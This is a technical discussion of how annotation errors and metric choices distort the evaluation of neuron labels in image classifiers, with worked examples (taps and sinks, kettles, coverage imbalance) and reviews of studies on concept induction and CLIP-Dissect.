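Neuron 17, labelled "stem", is the most suspicious case. It fires on nearly all pictures of dining rooms, where a stem probably belongs to a wine glass or a flower. But "stem" is also an abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and an image search for it probably returns many classroom posters. The neuron fired on the search results about as often as on pictures for unrelated labels. The activation rates alone can't show whether the search returned pictures of the wrong meaning or the neuron responds to something else in dining rooms, such as tables.

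A "pylon" can be a tower for power lines or, in North America, a traffic cone. A search for "pylon" together with "posters" may also return printed posters of pylons rather than streets that contain both objects. Neuron 53 fired less often on these pictures than on pictures for other labels, but it fired on more than half of the street scenes.

The other two cases are weaker. "Nuts" can be food or hardware, and GPT-4's "Kitchen" suggests food, but neuron 25 rarely fired on any of Google's pictures. A "stretcher" can carry a patient or join the legs of a chair, and the second meaning fits a living room better. If the search returned ambulance equipment, this made little visible difference, since neuron 42 fired slightly more often on the "stretcher" results than on living rooms.

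We can calculate how many wrong pictures the test tolerates. Let $s$ be the share of search results that show the intended meaning, $a$ the share of those pictures that fire the neuron, and $b$ the share of the remaining results that fire it. The measured target activation rate is

$$r = sa + (1-s)b.$$

If $a$ is greater than $b$, the label reaches the 80% threshold only if

$$s \geq \frac{0.8-b}{a-b}.$$

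If a neuron fires on 95% of pictures with the intended meaning and 20% of the others, its label passes the test only if at least 80% of the search results show the intended meaning. If the neuron fires on 70% of the others, 40% of the results is enough. The test is therefore more likely to reject a correct label for a selective neuron than for one that fires on most pictures.

An ambiguous label can also pass the test. In the SUN2012 study, Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed the label "shell" for neuron 32, which fired on exactly 80% of the target images. If the search returned the full 100 pictures, of which they used 80 for this test, they would have rejected the label if the neuron had fired on one fewer. The neuron also fired on 85% of the held-out pictures for "shell", compared with 46% of those for other labels, so it seems to respond to something in the search results.

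Those results could include seashells, eggshells, ammunition and the logo of an oil company. The network's ten scene categories include bathrooms, where people display seashells, and highways, where there are petrol stations. Sen Sarma and colleagues do not specify what the annotators meant by "shell" or what the retrieved pictures show, so the neuron could have passed the test by responding to something the annotators did not mean.

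## How label errors change the measured fit between a neuron and a concept

Annotators and matching programs can both cause missing labels and extra labels, and the same arithmetic covers both.

For a given concept, let $s$ be the chance that a picture's record lists the concept when the picture contains it, and $f$ the chance that the record lists it when the picture does not. Missing labels lower $s$ and extra labels raise $f$. Perfect records have $s=1$ and $f=0$.

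### The measured concept share

Let $p$ be the true concept share, which is the share of the images firing the neuron that show the concept. Of 100 such images, $100p$ show the concept, and the records list it for $100ps$ of them. The other $100(1-p)$ images do not show it, but the records list it anyway for $100(1-p)f$. Adding the two groups and dividing by 100 gives

$$\text{measured share} = sp + f(1-p).$$

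For example, suppose that 80 of the 100 images contain a chair, and that $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$. The records correctly list a chair for 72 images and wrongly for one more, so the measured share is 0.73 instead of 0.80.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) use the same formula for classifiers that learn from faulty labels, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. In that field, data with $f=0$ are called "positive and unlabelled". A listed concept is certainly present, and an unlisted one may be present or absent, as in the open-world reading.

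The formula assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same for images that activate the neuron and images that don't. This holds if annotators make mistakes at random, but not if they make more mistakes on the kind of scene that the neuron responds to.

Anyone who knows the error rates can also run the formula backwards and recover the true share:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{s-f}.$$

But the rates differ from concept to concept, so a researcher would have to measure them for every candidate name.

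### How a companion object can win

If annotators missed every kind of object equally often and added no false labels, all the measured shares would shrink by the same factor and the best name would still rank first. Unequal rates can change the ranking. For example, taps are easier to overlook than sinks because they are smaller, and the two usually appear together.

A hypothetical neuron responds to taps. It fires on 100 images, of which 90 show a tap and 70 show a sink. It does not fire on another 100 images, of which 10 show a tap and 10 show a sink. The annotator labels 60% of the taps and 95% of the sinks, and never labels an object that isn't there.

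| | Tap, true | Tap, measured | Sink, true | Sink, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| Share of quiet images with the object | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Overlap | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Target activation rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The measured share for taps is $0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.54$, and for sinks it is $0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665$, so a program that ranks names by concept share calls this a sink neuron. Overlap and correlation lead to the same wrong name. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a neuron that fires on exactly the images with the concept scores 1.)

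Collecting more images would only bring the measured share for taps closer to 0.54. To get the right answer, the annotator would have to record at least 74% of taps. This minimum rises when the companion object is more common. If sinks appeared in 85 of the 100 firing images, the annotator would have to record about 90% of taps.

Only the target activation rate still favours taps. It depends only on the images whose records list a tap, and if the annotator overlooks taps at random, the images still labelled with one are just as likely to activate the neuron as before.

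### Why the covariance shrinks

The concept share counts only whether the neuron fires. To use the activations themselves, many methods start from the covariance, which is positive when the neuron tends to be more active on images with the concept and negative when it tends to be less active. Let $A$ be the activation, let $C$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let $L$ be 1 if the record lists it and 0 if not. Writing $E$ for an average over all images, the covariance of activation and label is

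$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,L) = E[AL] - E[A]\,E[L].$$

Among images without the concept, the average of $L$ is $f$, and among images with it, the average is $s$. Both cases fit into the single expression $f+(s-f)C$. If the errors don't depend on the neuron once we know $C$, we can put this expression in place of $L$ in both averages:

$$E[L] = f + (s-f)\,E[C], \qquad E[AL] = f\,E[A] + (s-f)\,E[AC].$$

When we substitute these into the covariance, the terms with $f\,E[A]$ cancel, leaving

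$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,L) = (s-f)\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,C).$$

For the taps, $s-f$ is 0.6, and the covariance falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

If $s > f$, the covariance keeps its sign, and a covariance of zero stays zero. Such errors can therefore hide an association between a neuron and a concept but cannot create one.

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic when records misstate whether people were exposed to a hazard. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* points out that such errors weaken an association in data on individuals but exaggerate it in comparisons of group averages. The same exaggeration could appear in a plot of how often a neuron fires in each kind of scene against the share of that scene's images with a recorded tap. If the annotator records 60% of taps in every kind of scene, the recorded shares span a narrower range than the true ones, and the firing rate appears to climb 1.67 times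 as steeply as it really does.

Menon and colleagues prove a more encouraging result about the AUC, which here is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Let $\alpha$ be the share of images listed as having the concept that lack it, and $\beta$ the share of unlisted images that show it. Then

$$\text{measured AUC} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

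When a researcher looks for the best tap detector among 64 neurons, the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply to every neuron, so faulty records pick out the same neuron as perfect ones, given enough images. This guarantee does not cover neuron labelling, which compares many concepts for one neuron, because each concept has its own error rates. In the example above, the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.79 for taps but only from 0.81 to 0.80 for sinks, so sinks again score higher.

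### Extra labels and rare concepts

Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of the activations and the labels. Label errors change both the covariance and the standard deviation of the labels, which makes extra labels much more damaging than missing ones for rare concepts.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often crowd workers were wrong by comparing their answers with the dataset's own labels. For five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", nine workers judged each of 300 images, and about 13% of the answers were wrong.

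If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a worker with a 13% error rate finds 87 of the lizards but also reports a lizard in 1,287 of the other images. Only about 6% of the reported lizards are real. A neuron that fires on every lizard and nothing else has a true correlation of 1, but its measured correlation is 0.21. If the worker missed 13% of the lizards but never reported a false one, the measured correlation would be 0.93.

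This probably overstates the problem, because it assumes that people are as likely to see a lizard in a photo of a truck as to miss one that is there. But with these error rates, even if a majority of two out of three workers report a lizard, the chance that there is one is only about 6%. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the votes with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be present.

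### Descriptions with two parts

Some labels from concept induction, such as "open_fireplace, coffee_table", require a picture's annotations to include both objects. If an annotator records each object 70% of the time and the omissions are independent, the annotations include both objects for only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of the pictures that contain both. For a label that requires three objects, the figure is 34%.

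The omissions may not be independent. An annotator who hurries through certain pictures may leave both objects out of them, and the share could then be as high as 70%. It could also be as low as 40%, if the annotator never leaves both objects out of the same picture.

This penalty can change a neuron's description. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 images of rooms with both a bed and a table, but not on 100 other images, 20 of which show a bed without a table. With perfect records, "bed and table" has a coverage of 1 and "bed" has 0.90. If the annotator records only 70% of the beds and 70% of the tables, independently of each other, the coverage falls to 0.745 for "bed and table" and 0.78 for "bed", so the program chooses "bed" as the description.

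Missing labels do less harm to descriptions that join objects with "or". If two objects are present, at least one of them is on the list 91% of the time. A broad class in a hierarchy has the same advantage. In a kitchen with three appliances, each recorded 60% of the time, the program finds "appliance" 94% of the time but "microwave" only 60% of the time. Missing labels can therefore favour a broad name for a neuron that responds to just one kind of object.

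### When the errors depend on the scene

So far, $s$ and $f$ have been fixed for each concept. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, let them vary from picture to picture. With the same symbols as before, their equation is

$$P(L=1 \mid \text{image}) = s(\text{image})\,P(C=1 \mid \text{image}) + f(\text{image})\,P(C=0 \mid \text{image}).$$

People writing captions mention what seems worth mentioning. They may mention a bicycle in one photo but not in another where it is also visible, and they describe a scooter as yellow but rarely mention that a banana is yellow. One study compared captions with separate object annotations for 73 kinds of object in the COCO dataset. People mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. Omissions should be rarer in a dataset like ADE20K because caption writers, unlike its annotators,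 aren't trying to be complete.

Misra and colleagues then trained a network that separately estimates whether a thing is visible and whether people would mention it. It predicted the words in new captions better than an ordinary classifier, with a mean average precision (a score for ranking images) of 36.3 compared with 34.0. An ordinary classifier with the same number of extra parameters scored 33.8. A fixed omission rate for each word would not change how the images rank, so the improvement suggests that omissions depend on the image.

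Omissions of this kind can create a false association between a neuron and a concept. Suppose a dataset has 100 street scenes and 100 living rooms, with trees visible in half of the streets and, through closed windows, in half of the living rooms. A neuron fires on 80 of the streets and 20 of the living rooms, and trees don't affect whether it fires. The annotator follows Barriuso's rule and records every tree in a street but nothing behind a closed window.

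| | Images that fire the neuron | Images that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Streets | 80 | 20 |
| Living rooms | 20 | 80 |
| Images with a visible tree | 50 | 50 |
| Images with a recorded tree | 40 | 10 |

The true correlation between the neuron and trees is 0, but the measured correlation is 0.35. Every recorded tree is real, and the annotator applied the rule consistently.

To see where the association comes from, we can split the covariance into a part within scenes and a part between them. Let $z$ stand for the kind of scene, $a_z$ for the neuron's average activation in that scene, and $\ell_z$ for the share of the scene's records that list the concept. If the errors are random within each scene, then

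$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,L) = E_z\big[(s_z-f_z)\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,C \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_z(a_z,\ell_z).$$

The part within scenes is the earlier result applied to each kind of scene separately, and here it is zero. The part between scenes is positive because streets have a higher firing rate (0.8 against 0.2) and a higher share of recorded trees (0.5 against 0). This part is 0.075, which is the whole measured covariance.

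An association across scenes can also appear when the labels are perfect, if the object is more common in the scenes that activate the neuron. We can't tell from the covariance alone whether trees are more common in streets or only labeled more often there.

Comparing images within one kind of scene removes the false association in this example. Among street images, the records list a tree for half of those the neuron fires on and half of those it doesn't. However, if a neuron fires on nearly all images of one kind of scene and few of any other, there is little to compare within each kind.

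The scene affects both the neuron and the record, which makes it what Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, calls a common cause. Writing about comparative research on human societies, Bulbulia argues that the usual statistical tests cannot assess such errors because they arise from how the measurements were produced. To assess the errors in the tree labels, someone would have to look at the living-room pictures again, or at least know the annotator's rule.

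### A false association in recordings of children

Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2026), in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, observed a false association of this general kind in real data. Researchers who study how children learn to talk often give a child a wearable recorder and use a program to count how much each person speaks. Gautheron and colleagues compared human annotators' counts with those from two programs on 6,638 15-second clips.

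In the human annotations, the amount of speech from the child with the recorder had no detectable correlation with the amount from other children (−0.01). The correlation was 0.39 in one program's counts and 0.07 in the other's. Gautheron and colleagues attribute such differences to the programs assigning speech to the wrong person. If a program assigns some of one child's speech to another, both counts rise when the first child talks more.

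Image labels can go wrong in the same way even when the scenes do not differ. If an annotator mistakes some sinks for bathtubs, the value of $f$ for "bathtub" will depend on whether a sink is present. A neuron that responds only to sinks will then seem to also respond to bathtubs.

### Two opposite meanings of "recall" and "precision"

Researchers have long had names for the two basic rates in these comparisons, but they use them in opposite senses.

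| | Oikarinen and colleagues | Kansas State group |
|---|---|---|
| Concept share: of the inputs that fire the neuron, how many show the concept | recall | precision |
| Target activation rate: of the inputs that show the concept, how many fire the neuron | precision | recall |

Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, while the Kansas State group treats the neuron as a detector for the concept. Each usage is consistent, but what one group calls "high recall" the other calls "high precision."

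*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. All 300 explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the original evaluation. The paper defines precision and recall as Oikarinen and colleagues do. Precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that matched their explanations. Recall was 0.50, meaning that only half of the inputs that made the neurons fire matched the explanations.

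A third rate, the share of images without the concept on which the neuron still fires, is easy to confuse with the other two. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* reports this rate as 12.4% for neuron 62, labelled "buffet", with a cut-off of 20% of the neuron's maximum activation. It concludes that when the neuron is active at that level, "buffet" would be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This does not follow, because how often the label is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If one image in 100 shows a buffet and the neuron fires on all of those, it fires on about 12 images without a buffet for every image with one, so "buffet" would be wrong in about 92% of cases.

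### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al.) shows that 19 evaluation methods share one structure. Each calculates a score from two lists with one entry per input: the neuron's activations, and labels that record whether the concept is present. The methods differ in the formula for the score (the metric), the source of the labels, the probe dataset, and whether an entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a piece of text.

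This common framework makes it possible to test the metric on its own. For the neuron in the six animal photos, a reliable metric should give "pet" a higher score than both the narrower name "dog" and the broader name "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests:

- The Missing Labels Test removes each of the correct concept's labels with a probability of one half. The remaining labels stand for a name that is too narrow.
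- The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has about twice as many. The result stands for a name that is too broad.

The score should fall in both the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 images that contain a concept. Removing half of the labels lowers the overlap from 1 to 50/100, and adding 100 false labels lowers it from 1 to 100/200. The target activation rate does not change when labels are removed, because the neuron fires on all 50 images that still have a label. The concept share does not change when false labels are added, because all 100 images on which the neuron fires still have a label.

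The tests covered vision and language networks, as well as simulated neurons for concepts that ranged from very common to appearing in one input in 10,000. A metric passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. The table gives the results for real neurons.

| Metric | Score fell with half the labels removed | Score fell with the labels doubled | Outcome |
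|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Concept share | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Target activation rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC, with the neuron as detector | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

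Of the 18 metrics, only the five at the top of the table pass. The F1 score and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, both combine the concept share with the target activation rate. The F1 score always ranks names in the same order as the overlap, so the five metrics offer only four distinct choices. The results for two other metrics were inconclusive. The target activation rate fell for 45.7% of neurons because removing labels at random raises it about as often as it lowers it.

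Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the neuron and the label agree. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, removing half of its labels lowers a perfect accuracy by only 0.0005, because nearly all the images lack the concept and the neuron and the label still agree on those. Coverage is a form of accuracy, so it has the same weakness when few images are positive.

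The Kansas State group confirms its labels with two checks, both based on metrics that fail the Missing Labels Test. The 80% rule uses the target activation rate, and the Mann–Whitney statistic, divided by the number of image pairs, is the AUC of the neuron as a detector. The two checks together could therefore confirm "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets.

Many other evaluations have the opposite weakness of measuring only the concept share, because they show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the name fits. One reason is the cost of labelling every image in a dataset, which *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* estimates at about $600 for a single neuron and its explanation, with three workers per image.

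Adding a few random inputs does not solve the problem. Each GPT-4 explanation that Huang and colleagues tested had received its high score on ten text excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random excerpts would almost never contain "2001", so the false half of the explanation would almost never lower the score. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, correlation calculated on this kind of sample fell for only 60.3% of neurons when the number of labels doubled.

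Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that a metric can pass both tests and still be unreliable in other respects. Cosine similarity depends on a neuron's average activation, which is unrelated to what the neuron responds to. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a concept bottleneck model, cosine similarity's score for picking out the correct concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table (from 0.99 to 0.01 in the text). The other metrics' scores did not change.

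Random deletion also only approximates a name that is too narrow. When Oikarinen and colleagues used narrower and broader classes from WordNet instead, the five metrics that had passed with random deletion still passed. But the tests do not simulate an annotator who omits objects in only some scenes.

### Why no metric can make up for missing labels

The overlap and the correlation pass both tests, but both led to the wrong label for the tap neuron, "sink". The target activation rate fails the Missing Labels Test but led to the right label, "tap". These results are linked because a metric whose score falls when half of a concept's labels are removed will also fall when an annotator has overlooked half of the objects. A metric that is unaffected by missing labels avoids this problem, but would score "brass tap" as highly as "tap".

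Oikarinen and colleagues describe this trade-off for evaluations that use generated test images, with the prompts as labels. Most of these evaluations use metrics that missing labels hardly affect. The researchers call this desirable for such data but warn against relying on those metrics alone.

Using a different formula cannot avoid the trade-off. If the annotator of the six animal photos forgot to record "pet" for the cat, the list for "pet" contains only the two dogs, the same photos as the correct list for "dog". Any metric that uses only the activations and the list therefore gives both names the same score, although "pet" is the right explanation.

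Separating them requires information that is not in the records. Huang and colleagues obtained some by building two new sets of sentences for each neuron. To measure the target activation rate, they had a language model write sentences that fitted the explanation. To measure the concept share, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether each one fitted the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

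## Why a wrong explanation can score highly

Some metrics give excellent scores to labels that are almost unrelated to the neuron they describe. In the ADE20K study by Dalal and colleagues, all 50 labels had a coverage of at least 0.961, yet 30 of them failed the 80% rule on images from Google.

### High coverage, failed labels

| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Target images that fire it | Other images that fire it |
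|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | flooring, fluorescent_tube | 1.000 | 38.3% | 33.2% |
| 60 | paper_towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 25 | spatula, nuts | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 58 | plank, casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 20 | fire_hydrant | 0.990 | 5.7% | 13.2% |

A coverage of 0.999 on at most 1,370 images allows one or two mistakes. The explanation "Paper_towels, jar" therefore sorted nearly every ADE20K image correctly, but neuron 60 did not fire on any of the 87 test pictures. "Flooring, fluorescent_tube" made no mistakes on ADE20K but also failed.

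Coverage did not predict which labels would pass. Average coverage was 0.993 for the 20 confirmed labels and 0.992 for the 30 that failed. Of the twelve labels with coverage of 0.999 or more, eight failed.

Dalal and colleagues write that they would have rejected labels with low coverage, but no label's coverage was low enough. In the SUN2012 study, such a rule could have rejected good labels. Seven of the labels that Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed have a coverage below 0.961, the lowest value in the ADE20K study. These include "sink", with a coverage of 0.939, whose neuron fired on 96.3% of the target images, and "dish_rack", with a coverage of 0.892.

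A label that fails the 80% rule may still be right. Neuron 23 fired on 61.1% of the pictures for its label, "fire_escape", and on 18.3% of the others. That gap is much larger than the one for the confirmed label "building", whose neuron fired on 89.0% of the pictures for its label and 72.3% of the others. But 11 of the 30 neurons with failed labels fired less often on pictures for their own label than on pictures for other labels, and those labels don't seem even roughly right.

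### When nearly every image is negative

Suppose that $a$ of the positive images and $b$ of the negative images fit a description. The description sorts $a$ positive images and $|N|-b$ negative images correctly, so we can write its coverage as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N|}{|P|+|N|} + \frac{a-b}{|P|+|N|}.$$

The first term is the score of a description that fits no image, such as a nonsense word. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, this score is 0.990. Only the second term depends on the description, and it can add at most 0.010.

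The second term can also be negative. In this made-up example, a neuron has 10 positive images, all of them kitchens, and 990 negative images.

| Description | Positive images that fit | Negative images that fit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nonsense word | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| sink | 10 | 40 | 0.960 |
| saucepan | 6 | 20 | 0.976 |
| casserole | 4 | 8 | 0.986 |
| saucepan and casserole | 2 | 0 | 0.992 |

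"Sink" is a good clue because every positive image contains a sink, and an image with a sink is twenty times as likely to be positive as an image picked at random. It still ranks last because 40 negative images also contain a sink, and each one lowers the score as much as a missed positive image does. Rare objects avoid this penalty because few negative images contain them.

Joining two objects with "and" makes a description match even fewer images. "Saucepan and casserole" misses eight of the ten kitchens but still scores highest, because no negative image contains both. Among the real labels, those with two parts also score higher. The 33 two-part labels have an average coverage of 0.995, compared with 0.987 for the 17 one-part labels, and they make up eleven of the twelve labels with the highest coverage. The researchers confirmed 36% of the two-part labels and 47% of the others. That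 gap could be due to chance, but the two-part labels' higher coverage did not come with a higher confirmation rate.

The papers do not give the sizes of $P$ and $N$ for each neuron, but several clues suggest that $N$ was larger. For example, when Dalal and colleagues prepared the object names for GPT-4, they could include every positive image because there were few, but had to cut the negative images down to one per scene category.

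We can also make a rough estimate for neuron 60, which fired on 1.2% of the Google pictures for other labels. If it fired on the same share of the 1,370 probe images, or about 17, the other 1,353 would be negative and a nonsense word would score at least 0.988. The same estimate for neuron 25 gives 0.991. ADE20K images differ from Google's, so the true scores could be lower.

The runner-up labels also suggest that $P$ is small. For neuron 25, the second description was "whisk, solid_food", also with a coverage of 0.999, yet the neuron fired on none of the pictures for that description. Each of the neuron's two descriptions makes at most two mistakes, so if $P$ contained 20 images, at least 16 of them would need to be annotated with a spatula, nuts, a whisk and solid food. It is much more likely that $P$ contains only a few images of cluttered kitchens, perhaps just one.

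The rule for choosing positive images makes such small sets likely. An image counts as positive if its activation is at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, so one image with an unusually high activation can raise the threshold above the rest. If the highest activation is 12 and the next highest is 9, the threshold is 9.6 and $P$ contains only one image.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that a measure such as the F1 score could replace coverage. This would help with the imbalance, since a nonsense word has an F1 score of 0, but not when $P$ has only one member. If that member is the only image with both paper towels and a jar, "paper_towels, jar" also gets a perfect F1 score.

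### One wrong label among few positive images

A small positive set also gives each annotation a lot of influence. Suppose a neuron responds to kettles. Its three positive images are kitchens with a kettle, and none of its 997 negative images shows one. If every image is annotated correctly, "kettle" has a coverage of 1.

If the annotator overlooks one kettle, the coverage of "kettle" falls to 0.999. If all three kitchens also contain paper towels and a jar, and no negative image contains both, then "paper_towels, jar" scores 1 and becomes the neuron's label. An extra annotation can have the same effect. If only two of the kitchens have a jar, "paper_towels, jar" ties with "kettle" at 0.999. But if someone records a vase in the third kitchen as a jar, the score of "paper_towels, jar" rises to 1 and it becomes the neuron's label.

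With 300 positive kitchens, one overlooked kettle would still lower the score by 0.001, but paper towels and a jar would be unlikely to appear together in all 300 by coincidence.

In the real rankings, the first and second descriptions for most neurons have the same coverage to three decimal places, so their coverage differs by at most one image. A single annotation, or the way the program breaks ties, can determine which description becomes the target label.

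### The best of many candidates

Even with equally large sets, a search through many candidates will find some that fit by luck. For example, there might be 20 positive and 20 negative images, and candidate descriptions unrelated to the neuron. Each description fits any given image with a probability of one half, independently of everything else. The average candidate has a coverage of 0.5, but the program reports only the best one.

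| Number of unrelated candidates | Chance that the best scores at least 0.75 | Chance that the best scores at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A coverage of 0.85 would be strong evidence for a description proposed in advance, but we should expect the best of a million descriptions to reach roughly that coverage by chance.

The Wikipedia hierarchy has about two million classes, and ADE20K's 3,169 names alone can form about five million pairs. These candidates are not independent, since most pictures with a skyscraper also have a building, and ECII takes shortcuts instead of trying every pair. Both facts reduce the number of separate chances for a coincidence, but many remain, especially when the coincidence has to hold for only a few positive images.

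A control experiment can show how much a labelling method finds when there is little to find. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on video from a camera worn by one small child, paired with the words the parents spoke. They used CLIP-Dissect to name its neurons from a list of 30,427 words. The trained network's names included slightly less than half of the 200 kinds of object in their test pictures.

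Ke and colleagues then gave the same kind of network random weights in its convolution layers, so that those layers had learned nothing. The names still included about 28% of the objects. These matches need not have been pure luck, because a random network still reacts to differences in colour and shape, which are easy to pick up in test pictures of single objects on a white background. But such reactions don't justify saying that the random network had a neuron for rugs. The researchers acknowledge that some labels may be spurious, and they added a test in which a labelled neuron's activations had to single out the right picture from four.

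Selection also affects comparisons between methods. Dalal and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept that a labelling method had proposed, and compared the average accuracies. With a linear classifier, the averages were 0.9154 for the 69 concepts from concept induction and 0.9160 for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect. Keeping only the 22 best concepts from concept induction raised its average to 0.9599. The best third of almost any list will have a higher average than the whole of a similar list, so this increase is little evidence of which method is better.

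### Tests that almost any label passes

Testing labels on new pictures from Google guards against labels that fit a neuron only by coincidence, because a coincidence in ADE20K should not recur there. But the test works only if a wrong label can fail it, and neuron 43 fired on 85% of the pictures for other neurons' labels. A label picked at random would therefore have had a good chance of meeting the 80% rule.

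In the 2023 pilot study, Dalal and colleagues tested 29 neurons on thousands of pictures each. Four neurons fired on every picture, under all three definitions of a positive image. The searches had returned some odd results (those for "base" ranged from bed frames to military bases), so these four neurons probably fire on nearly anything.

The concept classifiers are an even easier test. Like a concept activation vector, each one separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it, using the activations $a_1, \dots, a_{64}$ of the dense layer. Dalal and colleagues trained it on 80% of the pictures and measured its accuracy on the rest. The linear version decides that the concept is present if

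$$w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_{64}a_{64} > t,$$

where training sets the weights $w_1, \dots, w_{64}$ and the threshold $t$. The researchers also trained a non-linear version, with similar results.

| Label | Outcome of the 80% rule | Target images that fire the neuron | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| building | confirmed | 89.0% | 0.869 |
| cross_walk | confirmed | 88.7% | 0.936 |
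| central_reservation | confirmed | 95.5% | 0.900 |
| casserole | failed | 45.2% | 0.975 |
| sideboard | failed | 21.0% | 0.920 |
| fire_hydrant | failed | 5.7% | 0.925 |

The classifiers are as accurate on average for failed labels as for confirmed ones. Their average accuracy is 0.913 both for the seven distinct one-part labels that passed the 80% rule and for the seven that failed it for every neuron that had them. For neuron 60's label, the accuracy is 0.917 for "paper towels", 0.967 for "jar", and 0.841 for the two together.

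Class imbalance probably doesn't explain the high score here. The accuracies for "fire hydrant" are consistent with a test set of 80 pictures, about 40 of which would show a hydrant, so a classifier that always answered "no" would score only about 0.5.

The classifiers succeed because the 64 neurons together carry enough information to separate two groups of pictures. The classifier for "fire hydrant" could be accurate even if it gave neuron 20 a weight of zero.

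A classifier can also score highly by detecting something that tends to appear with the concept. One of CLIP-Dissect's concepts was "Dallas", and the classifier for it reached an accuracy of 0.955. A network trained to tell kitchens from streets doesn't need to recognise Dallas. The classifier was probably detecting skylines, which appeared in the pictures of Dallas but not in most of the others. If the other pictures had been of Houston, the accuracy would probably have been much lower.

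Dalal and colleagues present the classifiers as a measure of how relevant a concept is to the whole layer, which is reasonable. They included unconfirmed labels because this kind of analysis was developed without a confirmation step. Every concept they tested was statistically significant at the 5% level, so significance can't help anyone decide whether a neuron's label is right.

### Traceability and truth

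Dalal and colleagues also argue that labels from concept induction can be trusted because each explanation "can be traced back to logical reasoning steps". CLIP-Dissect named seven of the neurons "restaurants" and none of those labels passed the 80% rule, but CLIP gives no reasons that someone could check to find out what went wrong.

An advantage of concept induction is that people can check and change its inputs. They can look up which positive images have a recorded jar and open those images to see whether the jars are there. They can also inspect the links in the hierarchy, correct a bad one, and run the program again to see what difference it makes. In a specialised field such as medicine, experts can choose the background knowledge themselves. The researchers call the labels hypotheses, and they published the 30 that failed.

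However, tracing an explanation shows only that its steps follow from one another. Suppose the knowledge base contains these statements:

1. Kitchen A contains object 7.
2. Object 7 is a jar.
3. Every jar is a container.

It follows that kitchen A contains a container. If object 7 is really a candle, the second statement is false, and the conclusion may be false too. The derivation is still correct, so a program that checked it would find no error. Logicians call such an argument valid but not sound. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if all of its premises are true.

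A trace also helps less with missing labels than with extra ones. An extra label appears in the derivation as a premise, so a careful reader can find it. A missing label prevents a derivation. The program counts a negative image as correctly sorted when the description does *not* follow from the records, so there are no steps to inspect. For most neurons, such images probably make up most of the score.

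The last step of the explanation is a generalisation from a few images, not a deduction. Given the records, we can deduce that certain images contain paper towels and a jar, but not that neuron 60 responds to paper towels and jars. That conclusion could be wrong even if every record were right. The same traceable procedure produced all 30 failed labels and the 20 confirmed ones.

### Possible causes of the failures

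To show that annotation caused a failure, we would have to compare the object lists with the neuron's positive images. The papers do not report this comparison for any failed label, so we can only look for clues in the activation rates.

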